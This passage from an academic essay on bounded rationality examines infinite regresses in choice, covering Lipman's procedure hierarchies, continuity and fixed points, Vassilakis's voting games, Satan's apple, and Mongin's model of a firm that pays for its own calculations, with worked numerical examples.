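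The first premise also doesn't imply that the agent can remove all its uncertainty. Lipman points out that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. The $3 trial run reveals what the full test will cost, but it can't reveal in advance whether the trial run itself will cost $3. Another computation might, but then its own cost would be uncertain. At the fixed point, each doubt has some procedure that addresses it, because a limit ordinal has no last level below it and the next level up is always available. But no single procedure addresses every doubt, so whatever the agent does, it takes some risk about how well its way of deciding will work.

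Under the second premise, the agent has a view of every option up to the fixed point before it does any thinking. Even if a bounded agent could have such a view, it might not know which option looked best. A shopper who can read every price label may still need time to find the lowest price. If comparing options counted as a computation, the agent would have to identify "compare the options first" as the best-looking option before comparing them. The argument therefore works only if comparing options doesn't count as a computation.

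### What the perceived best rules out

The third premise may be safe only because it excludes so little. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) describes the textbook agent, who works out what is feasible and what is desirable, then takes the best feasible option. He writes that this description "lacks any predictive power regarding a single decision problem", since whatever someone chooses, we can say that she considered it best. To give the description content, economists add that her ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available. Her choices must then be consistent, meaning that if she chooses an option from a set, she also chooses it from any subset that contains it.

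People sometimes violate this condition. Rubinstein describes an experiment by Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto as a choice between holidays at the same price. Holiday A offers seven days in Paris and four in London, and holiday B offers four in Paris and seven in London. Holiday C, with six days in Paris and three in London, offers less time than A in both cities but more time in Paris than B. Holiday D, with three days in Paris and six in London, offers less time than B in both cities but more time in London than A. People offered A, B and C tended to choose A, while people offered A, B and D tended to choose B. Someone with a fixed ranking who prefers A to B would not choose B when A is also available.

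This result does not refute Lipman's premise. He accepts that the presentation of a problem can affect how the options look, so he could say that A looks better beside C, and B beside D. His requirement that adding options leave the agent's perception of the old ones unchanged applies when a theorist adds levels to a single situation, not when a travel agent changes what is on offer. The model could therefore accommodate the observed choices or the opposite ones equally well.

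Karl Popper, whom Lipman cites in support of the premise, called the principle that people act appropriately to their situation almost empty, and elsewhere called it false. Each description fits one reading of the principle. The principle is false if a person's situation consists of the facts, since someone who turns down the better action because she can't factor a number does not act appropriately. Lipman needs the other reading, in which the situation consists of the facts as the person sees them, and it is hard to think of behaviour that would count against the principle read that way.

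Conlisk makes a similar complaint about economics in general. He thinks economists often start from an empirical finding and work back to some utility function whose maximization would produce it. One of his examples is Michael Grossman's 1975 model of health and economic circumstances. Grossman noted that variants of his model could explain any observed correlation between two variables.

Lipman agrees that useful predictions require further assumptions about the options, states and utilities at the fixed point. In another paper, he used the approach to explain why real contracts leave so much unspecified. The premise is best understood as a framework for building such models, whose predictions come from what the theorist assumes about perception.

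Rubinstein questions whether economists need to derive procedures from optimization. Herbert Simon described people who examine options in order and take the first one that is good enough, and he used the cost of searching to explain where they set the standard. Rubinstein finds this line of research interesting but sees no obligation to follow it. A theorist could treat the person's standard as given, like a taste. Lipman objects that direct assumptions about behaviour seem ad hoc. But the corollary leaves perceptions almost unrestricted, so a theorist who relies on it also has to choose assumptions, about perception instead of behaviour.

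In his 1999 paper, Lipman answers the regress differently. If a model only represents an agent's preferences, it makes no sense to ask how the agent could carry out the model's optimization, because the optimization is just the theorist's way of describing what the agent manages to do. The model's content then lies in the conditions the preferences must satisfy. This makes the regress irrelevant to the theorist but does not show that the hierarchy ends.

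### A fixed point with no best option

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion does not follow unless some option looks best, and the theorems do not guarantee this. Suppose that for every positive whole number *n* there is a procedure that runs *n* computations and then acts, and that its perceived value, after subtracting all costs, is

1 − 1/*n*.

Stopping after ten computations is worth 0.9, after a hundred 0.99, and after a thousand 0.999. A procedure that never stops is worth nothing, because it never leads to an action, and every other option is also worth nothing. The example meets Lipman's conditions, because he allows procedures that never stop, and the only requirement the theorems place on perceived values is that they stay the same as the theorist adds levels. The hierarchy therefore has a fixed point, which contains all these procedures. None of them is best, because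 one more computation would always be slightly better.

In this example the third premise can't be true. Whatever the agent does, it takes one option while perceiving another as better, which is the behaviour Lipman considered inexplicable. The agent could run 100 computations and settle for a value within 0.01 of 1, but it would still perceive running 101 as better.

In a variant, every finite level has a best option but the fixed point does not. Suppose that for each *n*, a procedure with a single computation first becomes available at level *n* and is worth 1 − 1/*n*. All other options are worth nothing. The best option is worth 0.9 in D10 and 0.99 in D100, but Dω has no best option. Later levels add only worthless options, so the fixed point has no best option either.

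A larger penalty on computation can restore a maximum. If each computation in the original example lowered a procedure's value by a further 0.01, the procedure with *n* computations would have a value of 1 − 1/*n* − 0.01*n*, which is highest at 0.8, when *n* is 10. This change doesn't help in the variant, because every procedure there runs only one computation, so all their values fall by the same amount. The variant would have a maximum again if the penalty were sufficiently larger for computations from higher levels than for those from lower ones.

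Another remedy, which works in both versions, is to assume that the agent perceives value coarsely, for example by rounding every value down to the nearest hundredth. Values between 0 and 1 can then take at most 101 levels, so one of the levels that occur must be the highest. In the original example, every procedure that stops after 100 or more computations appears to be worth 0.99. The agent now has a best option, but infinitely many procedures tie for best, so the model no longer predicts how long the agent will think.

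Mathematicians usually guarantee a maximum by assuming that the set of options is compact and that value is continuous. Roughly, compactness means that every infinite sequence of options has a subsequence that approaches some option in the set. Continuity means that whenever options approach a limit, their values approach the value of that limit. In the original example, the longer a procedure runs before stopping, the more steps it shares with the procedure that never stops, so it is natural to treat never stopping as the limit. The values of these procedures approach 1, but the value of never stopping is 0. For continuity to hold, computing forever without acting would have to be worth 1, which makes no sense for someone who has to act.

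A related difficulty arises in the theory of optimal stopping, which studies when to stop observing or searching. One simple rule is to continue whenever taking one more step and then stopping would be better than stopping now. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* identifies a class of problems in which this rule is optimal if there is a deadline, but requires additional conditions to extend the result to problems without one. In the original example, an agent that runs one computation and then follows the rule will always run another if it can. It obtains 0.999, the best value possible, if there is a deadline of 1,000 computations, but computes forever and obtains nothing if there is no deadline.

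## Continuity and shorter routes to the limit

Lipman's hierarchy usually continues past ω because Dω leaves out procedures that draw on every finite level. Other hierarchies that grow by repeating a similar step stop at ω. Whether a hierarchy stops there depends on whether its step is continuous.

An operation F is continuous at the limit of a growing sequence X0, X1, X2, … if applying it to the limit gives the same result as applying it to every member and then taking the limit:

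F(lim Xn) = lim F(Xn).

The operation that adds each member's successor to a set of whole numbers turns {0} into {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and so on. The limit is the set of all whole numbers, which is a fixed point. Applying the operation to each finite set and then combining the results also gives all the whole numbers, so the two sides agree. The host's rule for invitations is not continuous. It adds Zoe to the combined list at ω but not in any finite round, so only the left-hand side includes her.

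Continuity guarantees a fixed point at ω if each member of the sequence comes from applying F to the one before. By continuity, F(lim Xn) = lim F(Xn). The right-hand side is the limit of X1, X2, X3 and so on, which is the original sequence without its first member. Dropping the first member of an endless growing sequence does not change its limit, so F(lim Xn) = lim Xn. A theorist whose operation is continuous therefore does not need ω₁ or any larger ordinal.

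### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists encountered an infinite hierarchy of beliefs in games with incomplete information, where players do not know everything that affects their payoffs. Suppose Ann and Bob are bidding for an oil field and neither knows how much oil it holds. Ann's best bid depends on her beliefs about the oil and on what Bob will bid, which depends on his beliefs about the oil, his beliefs about her beliefs, and so on.

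In this hierarchy, Ann's type is the entire sequence of her beliefs, one for each finite level. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that her type is equivalent to a single belief about the oil and Bob's type together. Her type therefore already includes her beliefs about Bob's type, and a level beyond ω would add nothing. Heifetz, in *The Bayesian Formulation of Incomplete Information*, extended the equivalence to a wider class of cases.

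Lipman compares the two hierarchies level by level. The possible amounts of oil correspond to the actions in his own hierarchy, beliefs about the oil to the procedures in D1, and beliefs about those beliefs to the procedures in D2. One difference is that each level of beliefs is built entirely from the levels below, while each level of his hierarchy also adds a new state set for the agent's doubts about the new procedures.

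The other difference appears at the limit. Some events involve infinitely many levels of belief, so no single level settles their probability, but beliefs at all the finite levels together do. For example, someone who thinks a coin is fair gives probability 1/2 to heads on the first toss, 1/4 to heads on the first two, 1/8 to heads on the first three, and so on. No finite number of tosses could establish that the coin will land heads forever, but the probability that it will must be the limit of those numbers, which is 0.

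Finite-level procedures can also approximate a procedure that runs one computation from each finite level without end. Each approximation follows the endless procedure for *n* steps and then takes some fixed action, so it belongs to a finite level. As *n* grows, the approximation shares more steps with the endless procedure. Lipman notes that we could define the limit of the hierarchy to include everything that finite-level procedures approach in this way. If each computation may use information from only finitely many state sets, this limit would contain all the procedures that Dω lacks, and the set of options would stop growing at ω.

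The agent's view of these extra options would still be missing, because its perceptions of the shortened procedures do not determine how good the endless one looks, as the example with no best option showed. The two hierarchies therefore differ, since probabilities must be continuous in this kind of limit but perceptions of value need not be. A theorist could assume that perceptions are continuous, but Lipman sees no obvious reason to, and his longer sequences make the assumption unnecessary.

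Even the hierarchy of beliefs is guaranteed to close in this way only under further assumptions. Mertens and Zamir's proof relies on topological assumptions, which concern what it means for states or beliefs to be close to each other. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1996) proves that a space containing all possible types exists even without such assumptions. But it also shows that a coherent sequence of finite-level beliefs then does not necessarily describe a type, because beliefs at all the finite levels can fit together even when no single belief about everything extends them.

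### Voters who choose the voting rule

Vassilakis (1992), in *Some economic applications of Scott domains*, argues that economists had been resolving such regresses one at a time, "by hand", when a general theory from computer science could cover them. One of his examples is voting. Suppose three councillors must choose between a park, a library and a pool:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
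|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Park | Library | Pool |
| 2 | Library | Pool | Park |
| 3 | Pool | Park | Library |

Two councillors prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. Whatever the council picks, a majority would rather have something else. If it votes on two of the projects and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the project.

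The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle found that this trouble is typical of majority voting, and that someone who controls the agenda can usually lead voters from any alternative to any other. He also observed that majority rule takes one line to state, while the voting rules of the US House of Representatives take 600 pages. William Riker, another political scientist, expected people who keep losing under one set of rules to try to change them. The councillors would then argue about the order of voting, how to choose the order, how to choose that method, and so on. Vassilakis reports that the economist Vincent Crawford had noticed such a regress in 1985 and considered it intractable.

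To make the limit well behaved, Vassilakis orders the strategies in a game by how much information they give. "Vote for the park or the library" is less precise than "vote for the park", and a least element, written ⊥, gives no information at all. Whenever a sequence of descriptions becomes more and more precise, the space must contain its least upper bound, the description that combines all their information and adds nothing else. A payoff function is Scott-continuous, after the logician Dana Scott, if

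payoff of the least upper bound = least upper bound of the payoffs.

In other words, better and better approximations to a strategy have payoffs that rise to the payoff of the strategy itself.

The map F turns a game g into a larger game F(g), in which players can also make proposals about how to play g. Vassilakis explains it for two players, each of whom chooses two things:

- a proposal, which is a probability distribution over recommendations to both players, such as "toss a coin, and both vote for the park if it lands heads and for the library if it lands tails";
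- a response, which is a rule that says what the player will do in g for every pair of recommendations that the two proposals might give.

Nobody has to obey a recommendation. The proposals and responses determine a probability distribution over what happens in g, and each player's payoff in F(g) is the expected payoff in g. The original strategies remain available in F(g), with their payoffs unchanged. For example, voting for the park becomes the strategy of proposing nothing and voting for the park whatever anyone recommends. Applying F again adds proposals about how to make and answer proposals.

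The limit, X(g), has to meet two requirements. The first, "no junk", is that every strategy from every finite level appears in the limit exactly once. Simply combining the levels would count "vote for the park" infinitely many times, because it gets a new name at each level. A space that meets this requirement could still contain strategies that no player has. The second requirement, "no exaggeration", excludes these by requiring the limit to be the smallest suitable space, one that fits in exactly one way inside any other space that meets the first requirement. Together, the two requirements determine everything about the limit except the labels on the strategies.

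Write Fᵗ(g) for the game that results from applying F to g *t* times. The proof that the limit is a fixed point takes one line:

F(X(g)) = F(lim Fᵗ(g)) = lim Fᵗ⁺¹(g) = lim Fᵗ(g) = X(g).

The first and last steps use the definition of X(g), and the third drops the first game from the sequence. The second step uses the continuity of F, and most of the mathematical work goes into proving it. The corresponding step fails in Lipman's hierarchy when the limit is defined as Dω.

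F is continuous partly because Vassilakis also requires the response rules to be Scott-continuous. By Cantor's argument, if every function from recommendations to actions counted as a response, a player with at least two strategies would have more responses than strategies, and no fixed point could exist. Scott continuity excludes most of these functions because it requires the response to a precise recommendation to agree with the responses to vaguer versions of it.

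X(g) contains some strategies that belong to no finite level, and their payoffs are the least upper bounds of the payoffs of their finite-level approximations. Lipman declined to assume this kind of continuity. Vassilakis can justify it more easily because payoffs in every game of his sequence depend only on what the players finally do in g. Making proposals doesn't reduce payoffs, so a councillor who spends a year negotiating over procedure does as well as one who gets the same project in an afternoon. This seriously limits the result's application to bounded agents.

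The construction also doesn't determine which voting rule the councillors will adopt. Economists often predict play by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Vassilakis notes that X(g) generally has several Nash equilibria even if g has only one. He leaves open the question of which institutions would emerge, even for the simplest games.

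The strategy spaces in X(g) may be infinite, in which case a computer cannot list all their members. Vassilakis therefore calls a space computable if it has a countable set of approximations whose order a computer can determine, as finite decimals approximate the numbers between 0 and 1. He proves that if the strategy spaces of g are computable in this sense, so are those of X(g). He did not know whether the payoff functions are computable, because defining them involves integrals. A player could therefore have a computable set of strategies but no method of calculating their payoffs or finding the best one.

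### When value jumps at the limit

The strength of the Scott continuity condition depends on how the theorist orders the strategies. Vassilakis describes one ordering that puts ⊥ below every strategy and leaves the strategies themselves unordered, which makes the condition "so weak it is almost vacuous". The condition is quite strong under a second ordering, which compares sets of strategies by inclusion.

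A puzzle from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, known as Satan's apple, shows what a strong continuity condition can exclude. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She would enjoy each slice, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. To put numbers on this, suppose that the first slice is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and that expulsion costs her 1,000. Taking the first *n* slices is worth

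1 − 1/2ⁿ,

which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Taking all of them is worth 1 − 1,000 = −999.

Each slice is worth taking, whatever she does about the others. If she takes only finitely many others, taking this one keeps the total finite and she gets to enjoy it. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and might as well have this one too. But if she follows this reasoning for every slice, she is expelled.

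Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the phenomenon "discontinuity at infinity" and see nothing obviously irrational in preferences like Eve's. If they are right, rational preferences can violate continuity. Continuity is then a substantive assumption about what a particular agent wants, and it is false of Eve.

The value of a plan can also collapse at the limit when the agent has ordinary tastes, such as preferring more money to less. In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a bank makes a man infinitely many offers between noon and one o'clock, the first at 12:00, the second at 12:30, the third at 12:45 and so on. Each time, it gives him the ten lowest-numbered roubles it has left, on condition that he then burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. If he accepts only the first *n* offers, he ends up with 9*n* roubles. If he accepts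 them all, he ends up with none, because he burns rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and every other rouble at some later one.

Scott continuity can accommodate Eve's case if the theorist chooses the first ordering. On that ordering, "take every slice" is unrelated to "take the first ten slices" and can have any payoff. If the shorter plans instead count as approximations to the endless one, the endless plan's payoff has to be 1, which is wrong by 1,000. But the first ordering helps only with plans that already exist in the original game. A strategy that first appears in the limit gets its payoff only from its approximations, so X(g) cannot include a disaster that results only from going through every level.

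Another response is to give Eve better advice rather than different preferences. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that an agent who can make binding commitments can escape such losses, as Eve could by committing herself to a finite number of slices. They argue that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects this defence because of its implications for other debates in decision theory. Even if the defence succeeds, commitment does not restore continuity, and it leaves Eve without a best option, since committing to one more slice would always be slightly better.

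### Uncertainty about one's own preferences

Several papers from 2024 and 2025 iterate something other than Lipman's procedures and find fixed points at ω using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. *Universal Choice Spaces and Expected Utility* (Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis, 2025) starts with an agent who is unsure of her own preferences. The saver, for instance, may not know how much she cares about having money at 70 compared with having it now. She could rank her options by a weighted average of two utility functions, with 75% of the weight on a patient one and 25% on an impatient one. But to choose 75% over some other weight, she needs preferences about weights, and she may be unsure of those too.

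Each level of this hierarchy therefore consists of probability distributions over possible utility functions for the level below. Arvanitis and colleagues assume that the original outcomes form a compact space with a measure of distance, and that the difference in utility between two options is at most λ times the distance between them, where λ is a fixed number below 1. This bound matters mainly because it prevents utility from changing abruptly between nearby options. The exact value of λ matters little, since multiplying a utility function by a positive constant does not change the preferences it represents.

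The proof extends Stefan Banach's theorem about contractions, which are operations that multiply every distance by at most some fixed factor below 1. "Halve it and add one" is a contraction with a factor of one half. Starting from 10, the distance from the fixed point, 2, falls from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. Banach proved that in a complete space, one with no gaps where a limit should be, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly from any starting point approaches that fixed point. In the hierarchy of preferences, each further level multiplies differences by at most λ. If λ is 0.9, less than 1% of an initial difference remains after 50 levels.

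Arvanitis and colleagues prove that their hierarchy has a fixed point, the universal choice space, and that it is the limit of the finite levels. This fixed point is both the smallest and the largest possible, so it is unique apart from relabelling. They point out that, unlike Lipman, they need no ordinals beyond ω. But their decision procedures are finite lists of probability distributions, one for each level up to some level *m*, rather than trees of computations. A list shows what the agent settles on at each level, but not how it got there or what resources this took. Their framework therefore excludes the endless procedures for which Lipman needed ordinals beyond ω.

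This framework also cannot represent Eve's choice, however the theorist measures the distance between her plans, because a continuous utility function on a compact space always has a maximum and Eve has no best plan.

In a second paper, *Universal Preference Spaces for Expected Utility via a Banach-type Functorial Fixed Point* (2025), the same three economists iterate the preferences themselves. Their operation takes a space of outcomes and returns the set of expected-utility preferences over lotteries on those outcomes, again with a limit on how steeply utility can change. Repeating it gives preferences over lotteries on preferences, and so on. They prove that this operation also has a single fixed point, and that the same holds for agents that consider a set of utility functions and may be unable to rank some options because the functions disagree.

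As with any contraction, the limit does not depend on the starting point. Arvanitis and colleagues construct their limit from a space with only one point, and observe that it is independent of the original outcomes. The limit is therefore the same for a person choosing a pension as for one choosing a holiday, and it contains no information about either choice. The universal choice space of the first paper avoids this problem by keeping the lotteries over the original outcomes as a separate component.

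In *Universal recursive preference structures*, Pivato (2024) models people who have preferences about their own preferences, such as a smoker who wishes she did not want to smoke. A person's type determines how she ranks pairs, each consisting of a type she might be and an outcome she might get. The smoker can then rank having no desire to smoke, and not smoking, above her present situation. A ranking may leave some pairs uncompared.

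Cantor's argument is a problem here too, because there are always more possible rankings of the pairs than there are types. Pivato therefore allows only continuous rankings, in which a preference for one pair over another remains after any sufficiently small change to either. He also assumes that the outcomes form a compact space, as any finite set of outcomes does.

Pivato builds his hierarchy from a single blank type. First-level types rank only outcomes, second-level types rank pairs of a first-level type and an outcome, and so on. The number of types grows extremely fast from level to level. With two outcomes there are five first-level types. Three compare the outcomes (preferring one, preferring the other, or ranking neither higher), and two consider only one outcome each. These five types and two outcomes form ten pairs, which a second-level type can rank in more than six trillion ways.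 Pivato proves that his operation is continuous at the limit of these levels, and hence that there is a universal structure into which every other structure of this kind maps in exactly one way. This universal structure contains uncountably many types even with two outcomes.

Pivato calls a pair of a type and an outcome recursively optimal if a person of that type ranks no other pair above it. Such a person is content with what she has and with who she is. There may be more than one such pair. Pivato notes that people of two recursively optimal types may each prefer their own situation to the other's, so the definition does not determine which type to become.

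There may also be no such pair. Suppose there is one outcome and two types, and each type would rather be the other, so neither is recursively optimal. Swapping the two types leaves this structure unchanged, and Pivato proves that types related in this way become a single type in the universal structure. That type is recursively optimal, because the only alternative that either original type preferred is now the type itself.

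## When every higher level endorses the same choice

Convergence theorems address whether the recommended choice stops changing, even if the set of options keeps growing. Mongin proposes this test in reply to Ryle, whose regress argument concerns intelligent action in general.

### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacks what he calls the intellectualist legend, the theory that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers some rule or maxim about what to do and then follows it. On this theory, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook by it, and a chess player has to run through the relevant tactical maxims before she can make a good move.

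Some of Ryle's objections rest on observation. People who make good jokes usually can't state any rules for making them, and people could argue soundly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of sound argument. But the objection he calls crucial is logical. Considering a maxim is itself an act that can be intelligent or stupid. If every intelligent act requires an earlier intelligent act of considering, that act requires another before it, and nobody could ever "break into the circle".

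The regress arises at two points. First, the person has to think of a maxim that bears on her situation rather than one of the thousands that don't. Ryle asks why a hero about to rescue a drowning man does not find himself thinking of a recipe. If the hero avoided this by first reflecting on how best to reflect, we could ask the same question about that reflection. Second, the person has to apply the maxim, which is always more general than her situation. A soldier may accept all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy and still be a poor general. Another principle about how to apply the others would not help him unless he could apply that one too.

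Ryle concludes that sensible acts differ from silly ones in "not their parentage but their procedure". A careful driver, for example, does one thing carefully, rather than first thinking about the road and then driving on it.

### Vicious and harmless regresses

In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin objects that Ryle's argument would count against every existing theory of rational choice, because they all treat an action as the result of some earlier planning and judge the action by the planning. It would count against Herbert Simon's advice to take the first option that is good enough as much as against maximizing utility. Mongin also gives two counterexamples from game theory to the assumption that an infinite regress always refutes a theory.

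Common knowledge, for example, has infinitely many levels. Suppose a referee reads the rules of a game aloud to Ann and Bob, who are sitting at the same table. Each knows the rules, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Game theorists routinely assume that players have common knowledge of the rules, and the endless series does not make this assumption absurd.

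The other is rationalizability. Ann and Bob each put down a coin. Ann wins if the coins show the same side, and Bob wins if they differ. Heads is Ann's best reply if Bob plays heads. Heads is Bob's best reply if Ann plays tails, tails is Ann's best reply if Bob plays tails, and tails is Bob's best reply if Ann plays heads. The chain is now back at its start and can repeat forever. Game theorists call a strategy rationalizable if a chain of this kind supports it.

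Mongin points out that common knowledge and rationalizability both have equivalent definitions that do not mention infinity. The rules are common knowledge if some event, such as the referee's reading, has established what they are and neither player could fail to know that such an event had happened. A strategy is rationalizable if it belongs to a pair of sets, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to some strategy in the other set. In the coin game, the pair in which each player's set contains heads and tails meets this condition.

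Mongin treats a regress as an infinite sequence, which is harmless if it converges and vicious if it diverges. For decisions, he considers stationarity the most natural kind of convergence, which means that the recommended decision stays the same from some level on.

He mentions asymptotic convergence as a weaker alternative, though he finds it less plausible. Suppose successive levels recommend producing 100 tonnes, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each increase half the one before. The recommendations approach 120 tonnes without reaching it, so none is final, but from the fifth level on they are all within two tonnes of 120. A firm that did not care about two tonnes could treat the matter as settled. We could also look for convergence in profits, which can occur even when outputs do not converge. For example, the recommended output might alternate forever between 100 and 140 tonnes while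 the profit approached $5,000.

Mongin is right that an infinite series does not by itself refute a theory, but convergence does not seem to answer Ryle. A saver who had to deliberate at every level before putting any money away would never save. The intellectualist's chef likewise could never start cooking, even if he would choose the same recipe at every level of planning.

Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, emphasises instead that a theory that explains intelligence by calculating and following instructions only pushes the problem back, because people can do these things well or badly. She adds that supposing the calculating is unconscious doesn't help, since this leaves its success unexplained. Here too, agreement between the levels would not repair the theory, because each level would still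 presuppose the intelligence that the theory is supposed to explain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Infinite Regress Arguments* leaves open whether all vicious regresses are vicious for the same reason. Mongin's test detects one possible fault, a principle of choice that keeps changing its recommendation as an agent applies it to more and more of her own thinking. Ryle was not complaining about that fault, but it would be a serious one in a theory of rational choice.

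### A firm that pays for its calculations

Mongin applies his test to optimization, using a small model of a firm. He adapted it from the more abstract model in his 1988 paper with Walliser. Labour is the firm's only input, so its most profitable output depends on the wage. The firm employs programmers to work out how much to produce, and pays them the same wage as its other workers. The model contains:

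- a finite set E of states, which here are two or more possible wages;
- a finite set D of decisions, which here are outputs;
- a utility function U, where U(e, d) is the profit from output d at wage e, before the firm pays the programmers;
- level-1 rules, which assign an output to each wage;
- level-2 rules, which assign a level-1 rule to each wage, level-3 rules, which assign a level-2 rule to each wage, and so on;
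- a cost function for each level, where Cₙ(e, r) is the cost of using the level-n rule r at wage e.

The number of rules grows quickly. With two wages and two outputs there are four level-1 rules, 16 level-2 rules and 256 level-3 rules.

Let b₁ be the best level-1 rule if the firm ignores the programmers' pay. At each wage it gives the most profitable output:

U(e, b₁(e)) = the maximum of U(e, d) over all outputs d.

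The best level-2 rule, b₂, takes the cost of level-1 rules into account. At each wage e, it selects the level-1 rule r with the highest value of

U(e, r(e)) − C₁(e, r).

The firm has still not counted the cost of using b₂. It counts that cost at level 3, where it ignores the cost of using b₃, and so on. Because the firm counts each cost one level late, b₂ may select a rule other than b₁, and that rule may give a different output.

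The regress converges at wage e if, from some level n on,

bₙ₊₁(e) = bₙ.

After counting the costs of the level-n rules, the firm still prefers the one it had already identified as best. Mongin distinguishes convergence at every wage from convergence at only some wages.

Whether the regress converges depends on the costs. Mongin assumes that at every level and every wage, a rule with more distinct decisions costs more than one with fewer. A constant rule, such as "always produce the large output", has only one decision, so it costs less than any rule that varies with the wage. He uses this assumption to derive the following result.

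**Mongin's result.** Either b₁ is constant, or the regress does not converge at any wage.

To prove this, suppose b₁ is not constant, so it gives different outputs at different wages. At any given wage, a constant rule that always gives b₁'s output at that wage would earn the same profit. The constant rule is cheaper, so b₂ selects it instead of b₁. But b₂ selects different constant rules at different wages, so b₂ is not constant either. The firm replaces b₂ at level 3 for the same reason, and this continues at every level.

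The replacement saves money because a firm that already knows the wage does not need a rule that checks it again. The firm still has to distinguish between wages to select the right constant rule, but b₂ now does this, and its cost is not counted until level 3. At level 3, the firm moves the task up another level, which again defers the cost.

If b₁ is constant because the firm earns most from the large output at every wage, the firm will choose "always large" at level 1. At level 2 it will keep this rule at every wage because no other rule costs less, provided that all constant rules cost the same. So in this model the regress is harmless when the best output does not depend on the wage.

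Mongin's cost assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose one rule gives the large output if the wage in cents is a prime number and the small output otherwise. Another gives the large output below $15 an hour, a medium output from $15 to $20, and the small output above $20. The assumption assigns the second rule a higher cost because it includes three decisions rather than two, although it is much easier to use. The proof does not depend on such comparisons, since it only compares a varying rule with a constant rule.

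The model is also narrow, as Mongin acknowledges. It includes the cost of calculating but not the cost of gathering the information that defines the problem, such as the cost functions themselves. It also covers only one of two ways a higher level might overturn a lower one. The firm's calculations can lead it to replace one optimal rule with another, but not to give up optimizing for a different method, such as looking for a profit that is good enough. Mongin considers that second possibility much harder to analyse.

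### A rule that changes and an output that does not

An invented example with two wages illustrates the result for the firm. In thousands of dollars, the large output earns 10 at the low wage and 1 at the high wage, while the small output earns 6 and 4. If rules cost nothing to use, the best rule, b₁, is to produce the large output at the low wage and the small output at the high wage. Suppose instead that using a rule, at any level, costs 1 for each distinct decision it includes. The table gives the profit from each level-1 rule after subtracting the cost of using it.

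| Level-1 rule | Cost | Low wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always large | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Always small | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Large at the low wage, small at the high wage (b₁) | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Small at the low wage, large at the high wage | 2 | 4 | −1 |

The best level-1 rule is "always large" at the low wage and "always small" at the high wage. The best level-2 rule, b₂, selects accordingly, so it includes two distinct level-1 rules and costs 2. At level 3 the firm counts this cost, so b₂ leaves it with 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 at the low wage. A level-2 rule that selects "always large" whatever the wage costs only 1 and leaves the firm with 8, so b₃ selects that rule. At the high wage, the level-2 rule that always selects "always small" leaves the firm with 2, whereas b₂ leaves it with 1. The firm therefore abandons b₂ at both wages, and it will abandon b₃ in the same way at level 4.

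This regress is vicious by Mongin's formal definition, since no level confirms the best rule from the level below. But at every level the firm produces the large output at the low wage and the small output at the high wage. If "decision" in the definition of stationarity means an output, the regress is harmless from the start.

The same is true in general if all constant rules at a given level cost the same. Each step of Mongin's proof replaces a varying rule with a constant one that leads to the same output. So the steps that prevent the rules from converging also keep the output the same at every level.

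The distinction matters because Thorstad cites Mongin's paper as an example of a convergence theorem, but for convergence he requires only that the rational options above some level all lead to the same ordinary action. The firm with these costs meets that requirement but not Mongin's formal definition.

It is also doubtful that the firm gains anything by changing its rule. At level 2 the change appears to raise its profit at the low wage from 8 to 9, but only because that figure leaves out the cost of b₂, which is 2. The firm must use b₂ to have the right constant rule at each wage, so its actual profit is 7. If it could have used b₁ without a rule for selecting it, it would have kept 8. If it needed a constant level-2 rule to select b₁, at a cost of 1, it would have kept 7, the same as with b₂.

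Making the costs tiny does not make the regress harmless either. Suppose each distinct decision costs 1 at level 1, one half at level 2, one quarter at level 3, and so on. A constant rule is still cheaper than a varying one at every level, so the rules never settle. The firm's calculated profit at the low wage now falls from 10 to 9, then 8.5, then 8.25, and approaches 8. In this regress, the profits converge asymptotically and the outputs are stationary, but the rules diverge.

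Mongin comments that his model is special in letting the wage influence every level, and that the regress could be quite different otherwise. This seems right, and the feature is odd in one respect, because firms often adopt a rule before they know what the wage will be. Suppose the firm in the table must choose its level-1 rule in advance and considers the two wages equally likely. Then b₁ leaves it with 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for "always large" and 4 for "always small". The firm keeps b₁ because a rule that responds to the wage is now worth its extra cost. At higher levels the firm still has no information that could make its choice of rule vary, so b₁ remains best as long as the ways of choosing it cost no more than the ways of choosing the other rules.

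### An output that changes and a regress that stops

Changing the costs can reverse the pattern. With the same profits, "always large" might cost 6, perhaps because a large output takes a lot of planning, while "always small" costs 1 and each varying rule costs 7. These costs satisfy Mongin's assumption, since both varying rules cost more than either constant rule.

| Level-1 rule | Cost | Low wage | High wage |
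|---|---|---|---|
| Always large | 6 | 4 | −5 |
| Always small | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Large at the low wage, small at the high wage (b₁) | 7 | 3 | −3 |
| Small at the low wage, large at the high wage | 7 | −1 | −6 |

Now "always small" is best at both wages. At the low wage, the firm would have produced the large output at level 1, but it produces the small one at level 2 because the extra profit of 4 does not cover the extra planning cost of 5.

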